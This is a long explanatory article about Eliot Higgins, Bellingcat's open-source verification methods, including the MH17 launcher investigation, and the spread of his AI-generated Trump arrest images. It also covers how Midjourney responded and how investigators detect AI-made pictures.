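# Eliot Higgins on AI-generated images, disinformation and open-source verification

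## Who is Eliot Higgins, and how does open-source verification work?

Eliot Higgins is a British investigator and writer who founded Bellingcat, a Netherlands-based group that investigates wars and crimes using photographs, videos and data anyone can find online. Bellingcat became widely known for tracing the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, and later for naming the Russian officers suspected of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in England. Higgins has also taken part in the debate about AI and visual evidence, notably since March 2023, when he posted AI-generated pictures of a fictional arrest of Donald Trump that millions of people saw.

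Higgins works in open-source investigation, which means establishing facts from publicly available material, such as social media posts, satellite images and databases, and showing the steps so that others can check them. "Open source" here means only that the material is public, whereas in computing it refers to software whose code anyone may read and reuse. A reviewer at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy thought it too late to insist on the difference, since the mainstream media have adopted the looser sense.

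### From forum arguments to Bellingcat

Higgins studied media technology in Southampton, dropped out and worked for some years in administrative jobs, according to Utrecht University's short biography *Eliot Higgins*. The Arab Spring drew him into investigation. In his 2021 UnHerd essay *What is the point of Bellingcat?*, he recalls spending much of his free time in 2011 arguing about the war in Libya on the *Guardian*'s live blog and posting links on the web forum Something Awful. People there shared videos from the fighting, and when a video made one side look bad, others asked how anyone could know it was real.

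Higgins thought that a reasonable question, and found a partial answer in a video from Tiji, a Libyan town that rebels said they had captured. On Google Maps, he saw that a mosque dome in the satellite image stood in the same position, relative to a major road, as the dome in the video. He then went through the footage repeatedly to match trees, walls and utility poles. This is geolocation, which means finding where a picture was taken by matching what it shows to maps, satellite images or other photos. Because Higgins had no more standing than any other online commentator, he published his sources and each step so that readers could check them.

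Higgins started the Brown Moses Blog in early 2012, under a pseudonym from a Frank Zappa song, and soon concentrated on Syria. He had no training in weapons, but taught himself to recognise the munitions in clips from the war by following more than 450 YouTube channels. One of his early successes, according to Reuters Institute's *Eliot Higgins*, was identifying the Syrian Air Force's use of cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area.

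Higgins founded Bellingcat in July 2014, days before the loss of flight MH17, with early money from a Kickstarter campaign. The name comes from a fable in which mice agree to hang a bell on a cat but cannot find a volunteer. In Bellingcat's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Higgins says heSet it up to provide guides and case studies for people who wanted to learn open-source techniques, and to give anyone using them a place to publish. Outsiders still contribute to its work. In *How Bellingcat champions open-source investigations* (2026), published by Australia's Public Interest Journalism Initiative, Higgins said that members of Bellingcat's 42,000-strong Discord server had helped to trace the vessel behind a 2024 oil spill off Tobago.

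Higgins's book *We Are Bellingcat: An Intelligence Agency for the People* came out in 2021. He is now creative director of Stichting Bellingcat, the foundation that runs the investigations, and director of its production company.

### How investigators check a picture

The basic method has five steps, though in practice investigators go back and forth between them.

1. **Find the earliest upload.** The oldest copy online sets a latest possible time for the scene. If a copy turns up from before the event, the picture is an old one with a new caption.
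2. **Geolocate it.** Large features narrow down the area, and small ones, such as a wall or a pole, settle the exact spot and the direction in which the camera pointed.
3. **Chronolocate it.** Chronolocation is finding when a picture was taken from clues such as shadows, weather and upload times. At a known place on a known date the sun's position is predictable for every minute, so the direction of a shadow gives an approximate time of day.
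4. **Compare independent footage.** Different people filming the same event from different positions should have recorded the same things in the same order. After US federal agents shot Alex Pretti in January 2026, Bellingcat confirmed the course of events from several videos, an example Higgins discussed in Prospect's *Bellingcat founder*, a podcast episode.
5. **Publish the reasoning.** Readers get the links, the coordinates and the side-by-side comparisons, and can repeat the work.

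Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* requires researchers to show their work. They may treat information from an anonymous source only as a lead, which they must confirm by methods that other newsrooms could repeat. The organisation marks corrections at the foot of the article. Geolocation has spread well beyond Bellingcat, and Eurozine's interview with Higgins, *We aren’t telling you what we think*, describes it as a staple of journalistic practice.

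### A worked example: the launcher that shot down MH17

On 17 July 2014, a missile hit MH17, flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, above a part of eastern Ukraine where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. Pictures soon circulated of a Buk, a tracked anti-aircraft launcher that carries four missiles and its own radar. Higgins and five others set out to establish where each picture came from and whose launcher it was, and published the result that November as Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014). The images follow in the order of the launcher's journey.

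| Place | Image | What the team matched |
|---|---|---|
| Donetsk | Photograph in the magazine *Paris Match* | Spot on the H21 road, heading east. The magazine gave the time as about 11 am, and the shadows fit |
| Zuhres, about 36 km further east | Video on YouTube, uploaded 17 July | Spot on the same road, still heading east. A tweet gave 11:40 am, which the team could not verify |
| Torez | Photograph; earliest copy found dates from 8:09 pm that day | Exact spot; shadows suggest about 12:30 pm. Three local tweets between 12:07 and 12:26 pm describe the launcher and its convoy |
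| Snizhne | Photograph | Street address; shadows suggest about 1:30 pm. Associated Press reporters saw a Buk in the town about three hours before the crash |
| Snizhne | Video | Spot less than 1 km from the photograph. The launcher is off its truck and driving south |
| Luhansk | Video from the Ukrainian Interior Ministry, posted 18 July | Exact spot in the city. The launcher is back on the truck, with at least one missile missing |

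The truck linked the pictures. It had a phone number on its side, and when *Paris Match* called the owner, he said that separatists had stolen it and that there was no other like it in the region. People posted the tweets from Torez about four hours before MH17 came down at 4:20 pm, so nobody could have written them to explain away the crash. The first tweet was posted more than twenty minutes before the time the team estimated from shadows in the photograph, which suggests how rough such estimates are.

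Russia's defence ministry disputed the Luhansk video. It told a press conference that the footage came from Krasnoarmeysk, a town under Ukrainian control, and cited the address on a roadside billboard as proof. The team found the place in separatist-held Luhansk and published a resident's photograph of the same billboard. It could not establish the hour of filming, so it relied on weaker evidence for the timing: the missing missile, the missing netting and the distance from Snizhne.

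Both Ukraine and Russia use the Buk, so the route alone didn't show where the launcher came from. To find out, the team collected 16 videos that people in Russia had posted of a military convoy driving from Kursk towards the Ukrainian border between 23 and 25 June. Soldiers in the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade had posted photographs on social media that showed some of the same vehicles with legible number plates. Eight of the videos showed a launcher whose three-digit number was missing its middle digit. The team called it Buk 3×2 and compared it with the launcher in the *Paris Match* photograph in two ways.

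One comparison used painted markings, which crews do not put in the same position on every Buk. The team skewed the photograph until the launcher's side lay flat, then laid it over a frame from the convoy. The remains of the number, a railway transport mark and a stray white splash all lined up. The other comparison used the rubber skirt above the tracks, which tears with age in a pattern the team called a fingerprint. They first checked that the pattern stayed recognisable over seven months, using three pictures of a launcher they could identify with certainty. Then they compared the *Paris Match* launcher with other launchers from both countries, and Buk 3×2 came closest.

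One stretch of the skirt did not match. The team reasoned that flattening an angled photograph would distort any damage that stuck outwards, so Buk 3×2 should have such damage at that point. Two of the convoy videos showed it. The team proposed this explanation after finding the mismatch, but the videos could have contradicted it, and any reader with the links could check them.

By the time Bellingcat published *MH17 The Open Source Investigation Three Years Later* (2017), photographs going back to 2010 had supplied the missing digit in the launcher's number, 332. A video that surfaced in May 2016 showed the launcher in Makiivka, just east of Donetsk, with four missiles, one more than in the Luhansk video. A commercial satellite had photographed the same convoy in Makiivka at 11:08 am, so the Donetsk picture must have been taken slightly earlier.

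These matches proved that a launcher from a Russian brigade was in separatist territory on the day MH17 crashed, drove south out of Snizhne about three hours before the crash, and later left with one missile fewer. To prove that the missing missile hit MH17, investigators also needed smoke-trail photographs whose lines of sight crossed near a field south of Snizhne, and above all evidence that only a state can gather.

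The Joint Investigation Team, made up of the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine, had such evidence. It also compared launchers itself and identified the same brigade; the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Update in criminal investigation MH17 disaster* (2018) also uses the word "fingerprint". In November 2022 a Dutch court gave three men life sentences and acquitted a fourth. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges relied on many of the same pictures, along with a protected witness, missile fragments from the wreckage, intercepted calls, and mast records showing that the phones of the men escorting the launcher had moved along the same route. Who gave the order to fire, and why, remains unknown. On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing, according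 to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025).

### The charge that Bellingcat serves Western intelligence

Russian officials have long said that Bellingcat is a front for Western intelligence services. Some Western journalists have voiced milder suspicions. Mary Dejevsky (2021) found the group's rise from a bedroom in Leicester to almost universal respect nearly too good to be true. Owen Matthews, writing in the *Spectator*, pointed to the Skripal investigation, for which Bellingcat admitted using confidential human sources as well as public material. He cited Dejevsky's earlier question of whether officials might be using the group's reputation to release information they would rather not vouch for.

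Higgins replied in UnHerd that the accusation came from ignorance of how Bellingcat works. He wrote that brokers in Russia openly sell travel and phone records on a large black market for personal data, and that Bellingcat's researcher Christo Grozev had used such data to identify the Skripal suspects as officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Bellingcat described the process on its website, and independent Russian media verified it. Higgins also recalled that when the Russian ambassador in London was asked for evidence of the link to British intelligence, the ambassador said he could not present any.

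For MH17 the reply is strong. Some of the pictures did come from an interested party, such as the Luhansk video from Ukraine's Interior Ministry, but anyone can check the location and the markings. The Skripal work is harder to defend on the same ground. Readers cannot repeat a search in a database that someone leaked and someone else sold, and even an honest account of the purchase does not reveal who put the data on the market. Dejevsky's question therefore remains open, though this is not evidence that an intelligence service was involved.

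Bellingcat's *Fundraising Policy* (2022) rules out contributions from anyone who seeks to influence an investigation. Bellingcat normally names its institutional funders, but its *Fundraising & Gift Acceptance Policy* (2025) lets them ask for anonymity where publicity could harm them, because Russia declared the group an "undesirable organisation" in 2022. The external auditors still see every name. Higgins told PIJI that up to 45 per cent of income comes from workshops, small donations and Patreon subscriptions, and the rest from foundations, postcode lotteries and the European Union, with nothing directly from individual governments. Bellingcat has received US government money indirectly, through past grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress finances. Higgins has said that this money paid for programmes to help journalists and researchers. He was also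 a fellow of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, from 2016 to early 2019. These ties do not amount to control over what Bellingcat publishes, but they explain why suspicion of such control persists.

A reviewer for the CIA's journal had a different complaint about *We Are Bellingcat*. The reviewer wrote that Higgins presents his agency for the people as something new, but that it looks much like a traditional intelligence service, with contributors such as a former Stasi analyst and several weapons experts.

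### What the method takes for granted

All five steps assume that a picture records a real place at a real time, which investigators in 2014 seldom had reason to state. Someone may lie about the place, stage the scene or alter part of the image, but a camera was still there. Geolocation tries to find where that camera stood, and investigators can work out the time from a shadow only if the sun cast it.

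An image generator is an AI system, such as Midjourney, that makes a new picture from a written prompt, using patterns learned from huge numbers of existing pictures. The result can look like a photograph. Bellingcat bars its staff and contributors from publishing images made this way. It allows generative tools in research, for instance to help with a geolocation, only if a person verifies everything the tools produce.

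In 2022, the District Court of The Hague considered a suggestion by some of the accused that the MH17 images and recordings were doctored. The judges found it "inconceivable" that anyone could have fabricated so much evidence, of such different types, so quickly and without leaving a trace. That argument depends on how hard forgery is. Image generators have made pictures easy to forge, but a forger in the MH17 case would still have needed a matching convoy in a satellite company's archive, phone records along the same road and tweets from before the crash. An investigator with a single picture and no second source can't check it against other evidence, and has to look for signs of AI in the picture itself.

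## What happened when Higgins posted fake pictures of Trump's arrest?

Midjourney released version 5 of its image generator on 15 March 2023. TechRadar, in *Midjourney didn’t flinch at fake Trump images*, credited it with more realistic hands, lighting and fabric than earlier versions. Higgins began testing it at once, and on 16 March he posted a Twitter thread of what he called "realistic news images", according to a fact check by The Dispatch. They included a peace summit between Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, and an early attempt at Trump's arrest. Higgins described the arrest as "an entirely fictional perp walk" ("perp walk" is the American term for police leading a suspect past the cameras).

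Two days later Trump predicted on Truth Social, his own social network, that he would be arrested on Tuesday 21 March, and called for protests. The expected charges concerned a hush-money payment to the adult-film actor Stormy Daniels. On Monday 20 March Higgins posted another thread, captioned "Making pictures of Trump getting arrested while waiting for Trump's arrest."

### From a street arrest to a prison break

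Higgins used simple prompts, such as "Donald Trump falling down while being arrested", according to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. The resulting images show officers with blurred badges surrounding Trump and pulling him down onto the pavement. Higgins had not planned a story, but he told BuzzFeed News that the images "kind of formed a narrative". Once the first ones began to spread, he decided to finish it, ending up with 50 images.

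In the pictures, police seize Trump outside a building that looks a lot like Trump Tower, and his family is distressed. He runs from the police, sobs in court and picks out a prison jumpsuit, which he wears with an orange tie in some pictures. He cleans a jail bathroom, works out in the gym and escapes through a tunnel to what appears to be a McDonald's. Higgins liked the burger scenes best. He took the escape from *The Shawshank Redemption*, a 1994 film in which a prisoner tunnels out.

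The pictures contained plenty of mistakes. Trump has three legs in one and wears a police utility belt in some. A BBC guide, republished as RNZ's *Fake Trump arrest photos* (2023), pointed out an arm that was much too short, a policeman's claw-like hand, and officers who seem to be chasing Trump while looking somewhere else. The lettering on badges and hats was nonsense. Higgins explained in Wired's *How You Can Tell the AI Images of Trump’s Arrest Are Deepfakes* (2023) that the object he described first in a prompt usually came out best, with more flaws in everything around it. Very famous people also came out better than less famous ones, presumably because the training data held more pictures of them.

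Some prompts failed altogether. Higgins asked for Trump carving a key out of soap and got an orange Trump made of soap. He also tried to produce a fake that a conspiracy theorist might want, showing Anthony Fauci, formerly the leading US infectious-disease official, laughing beside the financier George Soros. Midjourney merged the two men into one. Higgins was not worried at the time that such tools would hinder his fact-finding, because the faces still looked "a bit weird" to him.

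### How the pictures lost their caption

Higgins had expected perhaps five retweets. Some of the images had 2.2 million views when Ars Technica (2023) first reported on them, and two days after the thread began the Post put the total at nearly 5 million. Twitter counts a view each time a tweet appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several views. The total also leaves out copies on other platforms.

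Higgins's tweets gave readers several clues that the pictures were artificial. He mentioned "making pictures" in the caption, used the phrase "AI Trump world" in later tweets, and named Midjourney version 5 in a reply to a commenter. But these clues were all in the text, so anyone could save a picture and repost it without them. At least one Twitter user thought Higgins should have added a watermark.

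Within a day, people were reposting the pictures with new captions. Thompson (2023), in *Images Of Trump Arrest Are NOT Real Photos But AI-Generated Images*, traced some of these reposts for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. On 21 March an account called Buttcrack Sports tweeted arrest pictures with the line "BREAKING: Donald Trump was just arrested by New York law enforcement." The account's name suggests that this may also have been a joke. The same day an Instagram user posted a screenshot of the tweet in a slideshow with more of Higgins's images, and wrote that Trump was "getting arrested today". Many reposts also included a picture that Thompson did not attribute to Higgins, so some of the fake arrest pictures in circulation may not have been his.

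The copy with the largest recorded audience was also on Instagram. Lajka and Marcelo (2023), in *Fake AI images of Putin, Trump being arrested spread online*, a report for the Associated Press (AP), found that a post presenting some of Higgins's images as genuine had more than 79,000 likes.

Twitter left Higgins's thread up. The company prohibited synthetic media that might deceive people and lead to harm, but made exceptions for memes, commentary and posts not intended to mislead. When Ars Technica asked about the images, Twitter replied with a poop emoji, as its owner Elon Musk had said it would. Users added notes to some of the tweets saying that AI had generated the pictures, through Community Notes, a scheme that lets them write explanations under other people's tweets.

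Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relied on outside fact-checkers. They rated some copies "false" and others "missing context", but overlooked many. The Post found a warning on a copy from an account with just over 3,000 followers. There was no warning on a Facebook post by a blogger with three times as many followers, who shared one of the images and said officers had escorted Trump to federal prison. Quartz could still find an image of Trump in an orange jumpsuit by searching for the hashtag #trumparrested.

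### Did the pictures do harm?

Staff at Witness, a New York human rights organisation that works on visual evidence, thought an honest caption was not enough. Shirin Anlen, its media technologist, told the AP that people too often reshare such images without the context, and that a viewer "cannot unsee" them. Fortune (2023) reported that Witness's executive director, Sam Gregory, spoke of "context-collapse" when fake mug shots of Trump circulated in April. He meant that a satirical picture can become misinformation once it is separated from whatever marked it as satire. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, similarly listed Higgins's thread as *Parody AI Images of Donald Trump Being Arrested Reposted as Misinformation*.

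The reposts support Witness's point about how labels disappear. It is less clear how many people believed the pictures. The BBC guide noted that many of those sharing the images pointed out that they were fake, and that only a few people seemed to have fallen for them. The Atlantic also argued that few people were fooled. Even Infowars, a conspiracy website, told its readers that Higgins had used AI, and mocked him for it. But Ars Technica quoted a Twitter user who "legit thought these were real". The 79,000 likes do not show how many people were fooled, since people also like jokes and pictures of things they would enjoy seeing happen.

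On 23 March, the same week, Trump shared an AI-generated picture of himself kneeling in prayer, with a finger missing from his right hand. An earlier Twitter post of the picture had drawn thousands of replies from Trump supporters who, according to Quartz, apparently took it for a photograph, though a reply such as "love this picture" is weak evidence of belief. The prayer picture was probably easier to believe than Higgins's arrest pictures, because anyone could check a news site to see whether Trump had been arrested, but not whether he had knelt to pray.

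The most urgent worry in March was violence. Ars Technica warned that unlabelled images could do harm while online threats were rising. Hyperallergic's *AI Images Visualizing Trump’s Arrest Send Internet Into a Frenzy* noted that the New York police had put barricades around Trump Tower and the Manhattan Criminal Court. Tuesday then passed with no arrest and a subdued response from Trump's supporters, so there is no sign that the pictures set off unrest.

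Angelo Carusone, president of the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters for America, feared a slower effect, expecting many people to keep this image of Trump in their minds even if no indictment followed. That could happen even to people who know the picture is fake, and it would not show up in view counts or fact-checks. Gregory was less troubled by Higgins's thread than by how easily someone could run a coordinated campaign of such images to deceive people. Such a campaign might aim to make people distrust all images, which Higgins also came to worry about.

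Trump did appear in court on 4 April, to face 34 counts. *'A real worry'* (Saliba, 2023) reports that ABC News found that day that users had generated thousands of fake Trump images on Midjourney. Only about a dozen spread more widely on social media, even though interest in the subject was at its height, so the reach of Higgins's thread is little guide to how far a typical fake spreads.

### Higgins's own explanation

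Higgins gave reporters much the same account. He told the Post that he was "just mucking about", ABC News that he had made the pictures for fun, and the AP that he was casually showing how good and how bad Midjourney was at depicting real scenes. He told The Dispatch that he had not meant to deceive anyone. The test images of 16 March support this, because they show he was already trying out the software, with Trump among his subjects, before Trump predicted an arrest. He told Quartz he had assumed people would find a three-legged Trump "out of the ordinary", though he could not say whether an average person would notice.

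He drew a lesson from the episode only afterwards. In the Reuters Institute's *Will AI-generated images create a new crisis for fact-checkers?*, he said the thread proved how quickly pictures that appeal to people's interests and biases can go viral, while fact-checking takes much longer than a retweet. He also asked whether companies had the right to train image generators on real people who had not consented.

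Higgins told the AP that social media companies should develop technology to detect AI-generated images and build it into their platforms. Such software would examine the picture rather than the words around it, so it could in principle still work after someone reposted the picture without its caption. Experts whom Witness had brought together the previous autumn had considered a different remedy, in which the people who make synthetic media disclose and label it. Higgins had disclosed that his pictures were made with AI, but the disclosure was lost when people reposted them.

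### The lockout

On Wednesday 22 March Higgins tweeted that a viral thread about Trump was apparently "enough to get you banned from Midjourney, oops." He said he could no longer get into the company's server and that nobody had told him which rule he had broken. Users at the time typed their prompts on the chat service Discord, so he could not use the tool without access to the server.

The lockout is known only from Higgins's account. Midjourney did not answer questions from the Post, the AP or BuzzFeed News. Its founder and chief executive, David Holz, spoke to several outlets about free trials and moderation over the following two weeks, but in his published answers he did not explain what happened to Higgins. Higgins took the lockout lightly and did not begrudge the company its decision. "I suspect it was pushing my luck when I did the thread," he told BuzzFeed News. It remains unclear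 whether Midjourney ever restored his access.

It is also unclear which rule Higgins could have broken. Midjourney banned adult content, gore, and images or prompts that were "inherently disrespectful, aggressive, or otherwise abusive", but The Decoder's *Fake images of Trump's arrest herald the Deepfake era* pointed out that its guidelines did not mention political images. The Decoder's staff had no trouble generating pictures of Trump, Biden, Putin and Angela Merkel. A moderator could have called a violent arrest "aggressive", and the company left itself room for such judgements by telling users in the guidelines "We are not a democracy", according to a later Post report that Prasashan republished.

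Another creator reported a similar ban in May 2023, tweeting that Midjourney had thrown them out for making realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their wives, according to Futurism.

### What Midjourney changed

By the day of the lockout, Midjourney had stopped accepting the word "arrested" in prompts. The company gave no reason, but the word and the timing make a link to Higgins's thread very likely. The block did little to prevent a repeat, since The Decoder found that "Trump in handcuffs" still worked. One user cancelled a $50-a-month subscription in protest at losing a word with many innocent uses.

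Midjourney ended free trials on 28 March, probably for reasons unrelated to Higgins. Holz announced the change on Discord, citing "extraordinary demand and trial abuse", and the Post suggested non-paying users had been misusing the technology. Holz rejected that reading in Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza*. He said people had been opening throwaway accounts to get more free images during a temporary shortage of graphics processors, and this was bringing down the service for paying customers. Midjourney had briefly restored trials and required an active email address, but that had not solved the problem.

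Holz had an interest in playing down any connection with deepfakes, but the details support his account. He said free trials had only ever included version 4. Higgins paid $30 a month to use version 5, so ending the trials would not have stopped him.

Holz acknowledged that he had no settled policy on real people. "There's an argument to go full Disney or go full Wild West," he told about 2,000 users on 29 March, adding that everything in between was "kind of painful". Midjourney already blocked pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping, but allowed other world leaders, because Holz wanted to "minimize drama" and keep the service available to people in China. Users could get round that block too, by asking for the "president of China".

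A year later, Midjourney did restrict pictures of Trump. *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that AP journalists asked for "Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach" on 13 March 2024 and got a warning about a banned prompt. Holz told users that it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit". He presented this as a temporary measure for the US election campaign and did not mention the arrest pictures.

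Midjourney also faced more recent pressure. Earlier that month the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had published tests in which Midjourney produced election disinformation in 65 per cent of attempts, the worst result of the four tools tested. Higgins's 2023 thread may have contributed to Midjourney's reputation for lax controls, but nothing links it directly to the block.

This block was also incomplete. DIYPhotography's *Midjourney thinks Donald Trump is still the US president* described a test in which prompts for "the president of the United States" still produced images of Trump.

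Midjourney's written rules have since become more specific. Its 2026 *Community Guidelines* have no general ban on depicting politicians, but users may not make images of real people that could "harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm", or offensive or inflammatory images of public figures. They may not make images for political campaigns or to influence an election, a clause ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026 (*Midjourney Community Guidelines*, 2026). They also may not spread misinformation, deceive anyone, or deliberately mislead recipients about an image's origin. Midjourney blocks some prompts automatically and warns that a prompt which gets through is not necessarily allowed.

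Higgins's thread would probably comply with Midjourney's clauses on deception, since he did not hide that the pictures were fake. A moderator could still call a picture of police dragging Trump to the ground inflammatory, so he might lose his account under the present rules too, and Midjourney could now cite a clause as the reason. The rules would be less likely to affect the person who wrote "BREAKING" above the same pictures, because copying an image from Twitter does not require a Midjourney account.

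## Can investigators still tell an AI-generated image from a real one?

Investigators can usually still tell an AI-generated image from a real one, but seldom from the picture alone. In March 2023, Higgins told BuzzFeed News that he was confident because generated faces looked "weird". By 2026 his reason had changed. Weatherbed (2026), in *How the experts figure out what's real in the age of deepfakes*, quotes him as saying that Bellingcat's methods still hold because they "focus on provenance and context, not just pixels", though "the noise level is way higher now". Provenance means where a file came from and how it reached the viewer.

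Image generators had improved a great deal in between. Giancarlo Fiorella (2025), Bellingcat's director of research, said in *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation* that AI pictures could by then pass for photographs at first glance. He added that making them used to take programming knowledge and special hardware, but now takes almost no training. Realistic video followed in 2025, when Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 let users produce it from a written description or a still picture.

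### The fake explosion at the Pentagon

On 22 May 2023, two months after Higgins's Trump pictures, an image of black smoke beside a pale building spread on Twitter, where the accounts posting it said the building was the Pentagon. Saliba (2023), in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, reported that a verified account describing itself as a news organisation shared it at about 8:42 am.

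The fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon had visible errors. Bellingcat's Nick Waters pointed to the front of the building and to a fence that merged with the crowd barriers, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023). An expert quoted in Black Dot Research's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) and Disinformation* noticed grass fading into concrete, and a black pole that stuck out of the pavement but was also part of the fence. The windows did not match those in photographs of the Pentagon, and local firefighters said the building looked nothing like it.

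Waters also noticed that nobody else had posted pictures, video or an eyewitness account. This was the most telling sign, since a large explosion just outside Washington on a working morning would have had many witnesses with phones. A forger with a current generator could probably avoid the melting fence, and could start from a real photograph of the Pentagon to get the windows right, but inventing many unconnected witnesses would still take far more work.

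The Arlington County Fire Department denied the report just before 10:30 am. PolitiFact says local authorities debunked it within 20 minutes, which must count from when the image began spreading widely, not from the 8:42 post. Stock indices dipped and recovered. Snopes cites a 0.26 per cent fall four minutes after one prominent account tweeted the claim, but says only that the picture may have caused it.

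Several of the accounts that spread the image had badges that people associated with reliability. One posed as Bloomberg News and had a blue tick. The tick once meant that Twitter (now X) had checked who was behind a notable account. After Elon Musk bought the company, the tick became part of a paid subscription (Kristensen, 2023), so an impostor could buy one.

The old system would have exposed the false Bloomberg account, but it would not have stopped everyone who spread the image, because knowing who runs an account does not tell a reader whether that person checked the picture. The Russian state broadcaster RT, whose account was genuine and had a paid gold tick, posted the image, and more than 38,000 people saw the post before RT deleted it, according to Gizmodo. India's Republic TV broadcast a report based on the image. OSINTdefender, a verified account with over 335,000 followers that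 posts about military conflicts, also shared it and later apologised, Business 2 Community reported.

### Which checks still work

Counting fingers rarely exposes a fake any more, though Weatherbed still recommends looking for oddities in the architecture and in the people in the background. After US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, visual investigators at the *New York Times* examined unverified pictures of him. One showed an aircraft with strange windows, and Maduro's clothing differed from one picture to another. These oddities didn't prove that the pictures were fake, but the paper rejected them because they came from unknown sources and might not be genuine.

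The *Times* published a picture of Maduro in custody that Trump had posted on Truth Social, even though the picture was poor in quality and oddly cropped. The paper showed it in a screenshot of Trump's whole post, so its report that the president had published the image would be accurate whether or not the image was real.

Checks on the source don't depend on how good the picture looks. The account that posted it may be suspiciously new, or have no posts from before a recent date. Bellingcat runs reverse image searches on Google and Yandex, and uses a program called ExifTool to read the data a camera stores in a file. Plenty of wartime fakes involve no AI, and a search for earlier copies still catches them. For example, a video said to show missiles hitting an Israeli nuclear site actually showed an ammunition depot exploding in Ukraine in 2017. The search is less useful against a newly generated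 picture, which has no earlier copy.

An official source can mislead too. During the 2026 Iran war, the account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi. Spanish fact-checkers found that the pictures were real but the voice was AI-generated, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. An investigator who had confirmed only the source and the pictures would have missed the fake voice.

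### When the place is real but the video may not be

Geolocation can show that a video matches a real street, but someone may have altered what happens in it. Three staff members of Witness make this argument in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. (OSINT, short for open-source intelligence, is another name for open-source investigation.)

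Their main example is a clip that Iranian state media circulated on 15 June 2025, apparently filmed from a CCTV screen, of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajrish, in northern Tehran. Online fact-checkers matched the buildings and compared the clip with other footage, and one of them worked out the coordinates of two strikes. They judged it genuine. Specialists who analysed it with AI tools suspected that someone had altered it, because they found blurring around parts of the frame and thought the blast affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. Nobody disputed that the strike took place, but Witness describes the video's authenticity as unresolved.

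Both groups could be right, because an edited recording of a real street would still match the map. Witness considers this kind of tampering a more immediate problem than wholly invented scenes, since generators still struggle to consistently reproduce the details of real places. It doesn't expect that limit to last. The danger is greatest when a clip is the only source for a claim.

According to Fiorella, the standard of proof has not changed, and investigators still should not use an image as evidence unless they can verify it. Meeting that standard takes more work than it used to, because they spend longer on material that turns out to be a dead end and need more corroboration before they publish.

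Open-source verification can also fail for reasons other than AI. After an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, visual investigation teams reached conflicting conclusions, and some news organisations later amended their reports, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can't trust our eyes* (2026). The bystanders' videos showed the fire and the damage, but not who had caused them.

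### What AI detectors can and cannot settle

An AI detector searches a file for patterns that generators tend to leave in the pixels, and returns a verdict or a probability. In Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023), researchers tried one such tool on real pictures and on 100 images from Midjourney. It identified all 100 Midjourney images, but it also flagged six of 20 photographs by entrants in a photography competition as AI-generated and gave no verdict on a seventh. The misjudged photographs were mostly very sharp and brightly coloured.

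The researchers then compressed ten of the Midjourney images from between 1.2 and 2.2 megabytes to between 300 and 500 kilobytes. The detector classified seven of them as real, including every photorealistic one, because compression discards some of the pixel data a detector relies on. Adding a large visible watermark made no difference. Ten images are a small sample and the tool has had three years to improve, but this weakness matters most for Bellingcat's work because the pictures investigators collect from social media are usually compressed.

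Newer tools still make mistakes in both directions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found in a 2026 audit that the detector Hive had classified a real video as AI-generated, apparently because someone had filtered or lightly edited it. Of the tools tested, Sightengine was the most likely to classify images as real after AI had fundamentally changed their meaning.

Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead when most pictures are genuine. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real photographs. If 50 out of 1,000 pictures are fake, it would flag 45 fakes and about 48 real ones, so a flagged picture would be slightly more likely to be real than fake.

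Invisible watermarks are more dependable. Some AI companies embed one, called SynthID, in what their tools produce. But a watermark shows only that an AI tool has processed the file. In September 2026 one was found in a sharp picture of suspects arrested near RAF Fairford, an airbase in England. Lead Stories' *AI Enhanced Picture of Fairford Suspects NOT An Original Photograph* (2026) concluded that someone had probably used OpenAI's tools to sharpen a blurry picture of the arrest. In December a photograph of the US congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father also contained an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) traced it to blurring added to protect the family's privacy, and a version without the AI edit later appeared.

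Higgins told The Verge that a photo is "a real moment captured by light on a sensor or film". He accepts cropping and contrast changes, but says a picture stops being a photo once someone adds, removes or fabricates elements. The sharpened Fairford picture fails that test because the software had to guess at detail missing from the original. The Khanna picture is harder to classify, since blurring removes detail without inventing any. Phones complicate the test further because, as the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* points out, features such as the iPhone's Night mode already use AI on ordinary snapshots.

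The guesswork becomes dangerous when people treat it as recovered evidence. In CTV News' *'X' users asking Grok to unblur, fabricate images related to Epstein* (2026), Fiorella discussed people who used the chatbot Grok to remove redactions from pictures in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A redacted picture no longer contains the face, so any face Grok adds is invented.

### Chatbots as geolocation tools

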